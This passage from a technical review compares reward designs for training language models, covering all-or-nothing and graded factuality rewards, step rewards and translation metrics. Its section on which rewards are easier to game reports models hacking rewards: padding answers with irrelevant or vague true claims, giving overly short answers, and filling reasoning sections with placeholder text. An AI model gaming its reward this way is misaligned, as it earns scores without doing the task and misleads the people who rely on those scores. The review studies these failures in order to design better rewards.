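| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore as a reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward produced fewer errors than VeriScore, with almost no loss of general quality. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

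VeriScore also gives one number per answer, so the experiment compares a graded score with a yes-or-no score and doesn't test token rewards. The yes-or-no format isn't enough by itself, since answer quality still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same checking model also failed, because the generator learned to imitate the style the checker scored highly.

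An all-or-nothing reward barely helped in Jin and colleagues' web applications, where a graded score worked much better. The likely difference is how often an output passes, since GRPO needs both passes and failures in a group. If each output passes with probability $p$, a group of eight is mixed in this way with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

Suppose an output passes only if all of its claims are correct, and errors are independent:

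| Claims per output | Each claim correct | Output passes | Group is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 97% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% | 98% |

For a model that gets 10% of its claims wrong, the reward works well for short outputs and is nearly useless for long ones. By this calculation, it should also have failed on biographies, where fewer than a third of the claims were correct at first. But the checker flags only contradictions, so a claim that the retrieved pages don't mention can pass. The model can also leave out doubtful claims or answer "I don't know", which isn't possible when it has to write an application with a long list of required features.

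### Step rewards in reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, learned from rewards for its output format and the correctness of its final answer. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek explained why it had given up on rewarding individual steps. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. DeepSeek also argued that a model trained with a learned judge of steps inevitably learns to exploit the judge, and that retraining the judge takes additional resources. It still considered such judges useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

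Later work has answered some of these objections. The ProcessBench results suggest that, at least in mathematics, a large model trained on step labels can find many of the errors, although its F1 fell to 71.1 on the hardest set. Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule prevents one kind of gaming. But step rewards may still add little to a reward for the final result, as with the video-editing agent described earlier.

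In translation, there may be little reasoning to reward. When Feng and colleagues trained their model to translate without writing out any reasoning, it scored 69.62 on COMETKiwi for English–Chinese, compared with 69.43 with reasoning.

### Which rewards are easier to game?

Rewarding many small parts of an output gives a model more chances to earn points without doing the task, as in the earlier examples of empty "thinking" steps and filler words. Scoring individual claims can have the same effect, even when the scores are combined into one final reward. Models trained on VeriScore added true but irrelevant facts or switched to vague statements that were trivially correct.

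Models can also exploit whole-output scores. The all-or-nothing factuality reward led to very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, but tripling the penalty prevented this. Ye and Benton's generator began exploiting a score-only judge within 200 steps. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, some Llama and Tower models earned the format reward by putting placeholder text in the reasoning section.

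Some tricks raise the score on one metric but not on another. Liu and colleagues found that a translation in the wrong language got a nearly perfect score on xCOMET. Kocmi and colleagues tested whether copying the source could produce high CometKiwi-XL scores. Human translations averaged 0.55, while untranslated source text got 0.23 and text that was half source and half translation got 0.38, so copying would have lowered the score.

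Whether a reward is dense or sparse matters less than what the judge misses and whether the model can raise its total reward by adding filler. Spreading a fixed score over tokens doesn't raise the total reward for any bad output, but it may help the model find existing loopholes sooner, for the same reason it can speed up useful learning.

### Choosing between a score and marked errors

A single score is often enough for short outputs. When an output has only ten or twenty words, a few samples can show which choice lowered the score. Professional translators also rated Ramos and colleagues' two versions of NLLB about equally. In a long document, one wrong figure among a thousand correct words barely changes the score, so marking the error should help more. An intermediate option is to have the model edit its drafts, as in PEGRL, and compare the scores of versions that differ in only a few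 words.

Which kind of score to use depends partly on how often the model makes errors. If nearly every output has an error, a developer needs a graded score or marked error spans, because an all-or-nothing reward will give every output in most groups the same value. If about half of the outputs are error-free, the all-or-nothing reward is informative and simple. Once errors become rare, error spans and all-or-nothing scores both provide little training signal, and comparisons between good outputs may be more useful.

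Some faults are also much easier to locate than others. Error spans work well for a wrong dose, name or percentage, while a single score is safer for omissions, dull style and badly ordered arguments. The BALTO results suggest that imprecise spans can be worse than a single score.

Scores are the cheaper signal wherever a reliable metric exists. *SSR-Zero* (2025) does without references or a separate reward model by having the model grade its own translations, but the model may miss the same kinds of errors it makes. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, WMT relied only on chrF++ because nobody had established that the newer metrics work for those languages. Automatic error spans would be just as doubtful there, so it may be worth paying people to mark the errors.

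WMT25's literary texts got the highest scores of any domain, though many people would expect them to be the hardest to translate. For English–Japanese, the best system scored 98.4 on literary text and 88.9 on news. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that annotators who look for errors may give high scores to translations that are technically correct but lose the author's voice. Unlike the news texts, the literary texts were also not selected for difficulty. For a model that scores this high, a reader's preference between two error-free translations could be more informative than an error count or an annotation with no errors marked.
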